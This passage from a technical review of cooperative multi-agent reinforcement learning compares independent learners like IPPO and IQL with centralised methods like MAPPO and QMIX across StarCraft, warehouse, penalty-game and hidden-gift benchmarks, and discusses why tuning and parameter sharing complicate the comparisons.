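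Gupta and colleagues tested this with six nodes that each receive a random number between 0 and 1. The team receives +1 if only the two nodes with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise. If each node sees only its own number and acts when that number is above 2/3, the team succeeds 32.9% of the time. Action-graph policies succeeded 95.7% of the time, and the other methods succeeded between 23% and 45% of the time.

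A second version adds an anti-coordination penalty of 0.5 whenever two nodes with numbers less than 0.1 apart both act. This makes acting riskier for each node, although the right pair is still the best choice. The other methods' success rates fell substantially, while action-graph policies stayed at about 96%.

Much of this advantage probably comes from sharing observations. The points in the graph contain the nodes' numbers, so every node can find out whether its own is among the top two. An independent node cannot know this, however well it learns. When Gupta and colleagues removed the connections between different nodes, performance fell to the level of the independent methods. They attribute the 45% reached by deep coordination graphs partly to chance, but that method also passes information between nodes at run time, which more simply explains why it beat 32.9%.

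The amount of shared computation grows with the square of the number of nodes and the square of the number of actions per node. This is far less than the number of joint actions, but a hundred nodes still need about a hundred times as much computation as ten. The nodes also need a working communication link every time they act, so the method is unsuitable for controllers that must keep working when communication fails.

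## How independent learning compares on benchmarks

Despite their weaknesses in theory, independent learners often match centralised methods on popular benchmarks.

### StarCraft, football and Hanabi

The best-known evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of battles against the game's built-in opponent. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues trained independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 SMAC maps for *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020). Each agent estimated values from its own recent observations and learned from the shared reward. Training never used the full state of the battle, though all the agents shared one set of network weights.

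Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, then compared IPPO with MAPPO, which has a centralised critic, and QMIX, which mixes per-node values, on 23 maps. They gave QMIX a tuning search as large as the one for the PPO methods. These are median win rates from the two papers, in percent. The MAPPO figures in the third column are ones that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues took from other researchers:

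| Map | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | MAPPO, as they cite it | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 83 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| 27m_vs_30m | – | – | 70 | 94 | 39 |

In Yu and colleagues' results, IPPO won at least as often as QMIX on 21 of the 23 maps. Its win rate was within four percentage points of MAPPO's on every map except 27m_vs_30m, which has the most agents.

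Clipping, the part of PPO that limits how far one update can move a policy, accounts for much of this success. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed it from the policy and value updates, the independent learners did poorly on all six maps tested. Lowering the learning rate didn't help as much as clipping did. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping suppresses the most destructive updates, which would make teammates' changing behaviour less of a problem.

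In simulated football, every player observes the full state, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same method. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this method succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts across six scenarios, against 3% to 16% for QMIX. In Hanabi, IPPO compares less well with MAPPO as the team grows. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89, but with five players the averages were 20.75 and 23.04.

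### Twenty-five tasks, including the penalty game

StarCraft and football might simply suit independent learners. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on a wider range of 25 tasks, all with a shared reward. They included the climbing and penalty games, each repeated for 25 rounds. In the warehouse tasks, robots carry shelves through narrow aisles and earn a reward only for a complete delivery. These are the average returns at each algorithm's best point in training, where IQL is independent Q-learning with a neural network:

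| Task | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, $k=0$ | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty game, $k=-25$ to $-100$ | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Foraging, 3 agents on a 15-by-15 grid | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 21.2 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 0.1 | 19.8 | 27.0 | 0.1 |

In the penalty game, all nine algorithms settled on the safe action once the penalty for a mismatch reached 25. They received a reward of 2 per round when 10 was possible, even with a centralised critic or value decomposition. Independence alone doesn't explain this failure, because Matignon and colleagues' independent tabular Q-learners nearly always solved the game with a penalty of 100 when the schedule for reducing exploration was carefully tuned.

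The climbing game gave almost the same result. IQL had the highest average, 195 out of a possible 275. If the reported spread of 67.8 is a standard deviation, two of the five IQL runs must have found the best joint action, worth 11, while one settled on an action worth 7 and two on an action worth 5. By the same calculation, COMA, VDN and QMIX each found the best joint action in one run, so IQL's lead comes from a single extra run.

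Centralised information helped most when agents could see little and got in each other's way. Papoudakis and colleagues compared two versions of a simpler actor-critic method that differ only in the critic. In a tiny warehouse with two robots, which seldom block each other in the aisles, the independent version scored 8.2 and the centralised one 8.4. With four robots, which often block each other, the scores were 26.3 and 32.5.

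IQL is also handicapped by learning from stored experience, recorded when its teammates behaved differently, whereas IPPO learns only from recent rounds. In the large foraging and warehouse tasks, this difference mattered more than whether the critic was centralised. QMIX also learns from stored experience and also did badly there, though Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its warehouse failure to rewards too rare for it to learn how to divide them among the agents.

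In some tasks, a shared reward does little harm. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained two players of Space Invaders on either their own scores or the sum of both. The independent learners did about as well with the sum as with their own scores. The players can't block each other, and each can play well by shooting as many aliens as possible. The shared reward also sums only two agents' scores, so the teammate adds little noise.

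### When StarCraft's best methods move to other tasks

More elaborate methods have since done better on StarCraft and football, but the gains often don't carry over to other tasks. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks without opponents. Of the four that add an exploration bonus to an older method, three (EOI, EMC and MASER) did significantly worse than the standard methods on most of the benchmarks, even where rewards were rare and exploration should have helped.

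EOI builds on MAA2C, a plain actor-critic method with a centralised critic. In a foraging task with seven agents on a 30-by-30 grid, MAA2C scored 0.71 and EOI scored 0.04. EMC builds on QPLEX, and in a game where pistons push a ball, it scored 265 compared with 991 for QPLEX. EMC also took an average of 19 days to train on the warehouse tasks, while MAPPO took 12 hours. CDS, however, was among the best methods on the warehouse tasks.

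No standard method scored highest on every task either. In a kitchen task where each cook works in a separate space, MAA2C scored 488 and MAPPO scored 0.3. In a cooperative version of Pong, QMIX scored 200 and MAPPO scored 13. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the default or published settings without extensive tuning, so poor settings may explain some of these gaps.

None of the 11 algorithms is a plain independent learner, so the benchmark can't show whether IPPO would have matched them. Its results indicate that a lead on StarCraft is poor evidence of a lead elsewhere, which weakens a common argument against independent learning, that newer coordination methods beat it on StarCraft.

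### Equal returns from different behaviour

Two teams can earn nearly the same reward while one coordinates much better than the other. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a test in which agents choose from a list of tasks spread over a grid. When several agents conflict by choosing the same task, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn. They compared methods in pairs on nine versions of the test, and in 121 of the 276 comparisons the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121, one team had at least twice as many conflicts as the other.

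They then trained three methods on the version with five agents and 12 tasks, subtracting 1 from the shared reward for every agent that lost a conflict. The starting rates below follow from the reported reductions:

| Method | Conflict rate without the penalty | Reduction | Conflict rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDQN (a factorised Q-network) | 0.097 | 22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | 0.141 | 11.7% | 0.124 |
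| IQL | 0.243 | 3.8% | 0.233 |

The return excluding the penalty changed by less than 0.4% for every method. Agents that lose a conflict miss only one turn, so avoiding conflicts has little effect on the task's own reward.

Of the three methods, IQL had the most conflicts and improved least. This is consistent with a shared penalty hiding each node's effect, but the methods differ in other ways, and the results come from only one version of the test.

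Independent learners don't always coordinate worse. In a foraging task with two agents that could see the whole grid, IQL and MAPPO had similar returns (0.994 and 0.984), but IQL had 65% fewer failed attempts to pick up food. In a small warehouse with four robots, MAPPO had far fewer blocked movements than IPPO, but it made only 0.12 deliveries per episode compared with IPPO's 2.7, so having fewer blocked movements didn't mean its robots coordinated well.

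### Hidden gifts

A shared key was enough to defeat most of these methods. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put two agents in a four-by-four grid with two locked doors and one key. An agent that opens its own door receives 0.5. If both doors open within 150 steps, each agent receives a further 1. A successful episode goes like this:

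1. One agent finds the key, opens its door and receives 0.5.
2. It drops the key.
3. The other agent finds the key and opens the second door.
4. Both agents receive the collective reward.

Each agent sees only the nine cells around it. An agent that finds the key doesn't know whether a teammate left it there, so Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift. The agent that drops the key gets no reward for doing so until much later, and only if the other agent has learned to use the key.

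Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, all with some memory of past observations. With every algorithm, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. MAPPO's agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Agents trained with QMIX, VDN and QTRAN stopped dropping it entirely and also lost most of their individual rewards. Malenfant and Richards suspect that these methods' shared value updates mixed the successful agent's reward with noise from the unsuccessful one. An agent that drops the key too early also loses its chance of the 0.5 reward, which discourages dropping the key at all. COMA's counterfactual baseline made its training unstable.

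Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent its own last action as an extra input, so that an agent that had just dropped the key would have a record of it when the collective reward arrived. Agents trained with this input by a plain actor-critic policy gradient succeeded much more often than random agents, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. The order of events mattered, since success fell to nearly zero when the agents instead received their last eight actions in shuffled order.

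Their results still varied a great deal during training. To steady them, Malenfant and Richards split agent $i$'s expected return into an individual part and a collective part $J_c$, which depends on what the other agent has learned. They then added a second-order term to the agent's update:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\nabla_{\theta_i}J_c\,\Psi,\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{E[\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)]},$$

where $o_i$ is what the agent observes at the end of the episode. An earlier form of the term used the other agent's policy. This form, called self-correction, needs only the agent's own, so each agent can compute it alone. The designer does have to know which rewards are individual and which are collective.

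Over 26,000 episodes, agents with and without the self-correction term reached fairly high success rates, but those with it varied least. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the term's sign, the agents competed for the key and joint success fell. The experiments support the term more strongly than the derivation does. One step of the derivation takes the gradient of the collective reward itself, which is a fixed number once the agents have acted and so has no gradient.

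These results don't show that independent learning is better than centralised training, because IPPO is independent and failed even with its action history. Malenfant and Richards suggest that PPO's clipping may be the cause, although clipping was essential on StarCraft. An ordinary Q-learner succeeded less than half the time, even after extensive tuning, when a single agent had to find a key and open one door. The failures of QMIX and VDN may therefore be due as much to delayed rewards as to the presence of teammates.

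### Which tasks defeat independent learners

Much of this pattern follows from how the reward depends on the team. Suppose a joint effort pays $r$ if $m$ nodes all do their part and $w$ if a node tries but any of the others fails, while staying out of it pays $s$. If each of the others does its part with probability $p$, trying has the higher average when

$$p^{\,m-1} > \frac{s-w}{r-w}.$$

A harsher penalty lowers $w$ and a better safe alternative raises $s$, and both increase the right side. A larger $m$ makes the left side smaller. In the ten-node example with the safe setting, the formula gives the earlier threshold of 92.6%. If a failed attempt scores the same as staying out, $w=s$ and the right side is zero. Trying then never scores worse than staying out, and the only problem is that its advantage, $(r-s)\,p^{\,m-1}$, may be too small to detect.

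| Task | Agents that must succeed together | Cost of a failed attempt | Rewarding safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 1 | little | no |
| Warehouse deliveries | 1, if the aisles are clear | lost time | no |
| Foraging | 1 or more, depending on the food | mostly lost time | easier food, in some versions |
| Hidden gifts, after opening one's own door | 2, one after the other | none | no |
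| Penalty game, $k=-25$ or worse | 2 | severe | yes |

The hidden-gifts task is a problem of weak feedback. An agent earns nothing extra by keeping the key after opening its door, so dropping the key can't lower its average score. Malenfant and Richards also tried penalising agents that kept the key after opening their door, but the agents then avoided the key altogether because picking it up could lead to a penalty.

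StarCraft is harder to classify because a battle has no fixed number of units that must act together. The shared reward includes damage and kills as well as victory, so agents get useful feedback before they can win. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that the obstacles in the matrix games are absent from the maps where IPPO did best. They suggest this may be because a battle turns a hard simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. They also found that IPPO is prone to relative overgeneralization in a task designed to cause it.

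Common benchmarks rarely combine a severe penalty for acting alone with a safe alternative. Of Papoudakis and colleagues' 25 tasks, only the climbing game and the four penalty games with a negative $k$ clearly do, and those have just two agents. The software that Papadopoulos and colleagues released includes a box-pushing task, where two agents can push a large box together or push small ones instead, but they left it out of their main comparison. None of these benchmarks resembles the ten-node example, so good average scores on them are weak evidence of good performance in a control system of that kind.

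### Shared networks, tuning and training time

Most of the "independent" learners in these comparisons shared one network, which trained on every agent's experience. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) classes IPPO with shared networks as centralised training for this reason. Sharing can remove much of the coordination problem. For example, if ten identical nodes each choose between two settings, and all use one network and always take its highest-valued action, they all choose the same setting. If the right setting is also the same for all ten, they need at most two tries instead of up to 1,024.

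Papoudakis and colleagues trained agents with and without parameter sharing. Sharing raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games, most of all where rewards were rare. The differences in the overall averages were too noisy to be conclusive, but some individual tasks showed clear gains. Valves or traffic lights that each learn only from their own experience would not get this benefit.

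Researchers use the labels "independent" and "centralized" inconsistently. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call Q-learners with one shared network "centralized", while Lee and colleagues call them independent. Gross and colleagues also trained their shared networks for 100 million steps and their separate ones for 100,000. This suits their purpose of testing finished policies, but it means the two kinds of network can't be compared fairly.

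Tuning can reverse a result. On the corridor map, MAPPO won 0% of battles in the figures that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite and 100% in Yu and colleagues' tests. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Yu and colleagues raised MAPPO's win rate from 63% to 84%, enough to pass IPPO's 83%, by removing redundant information from its critic's inputs. In a small warehouse with four robots, MAPPO beat IPPO by 27.0 to 19.8 in Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark, but IPPO made more than 20 times as many deliveries as MAPPO in Cardei and colleagues' tests. Both groups trained these methods for 40 million steps.

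Papoudakis and colleagues also gave IPPO and MAPPO ten times as many environment steps as IQL and QMIX, because the PPO methods can't reuse old experience. That is reasonable if simulation takes little compute. On a real machine, where each step takes time and may cause damage, IPPO's large lead over IQL in the foraging and warehouse tasks would be much harder to obtain.
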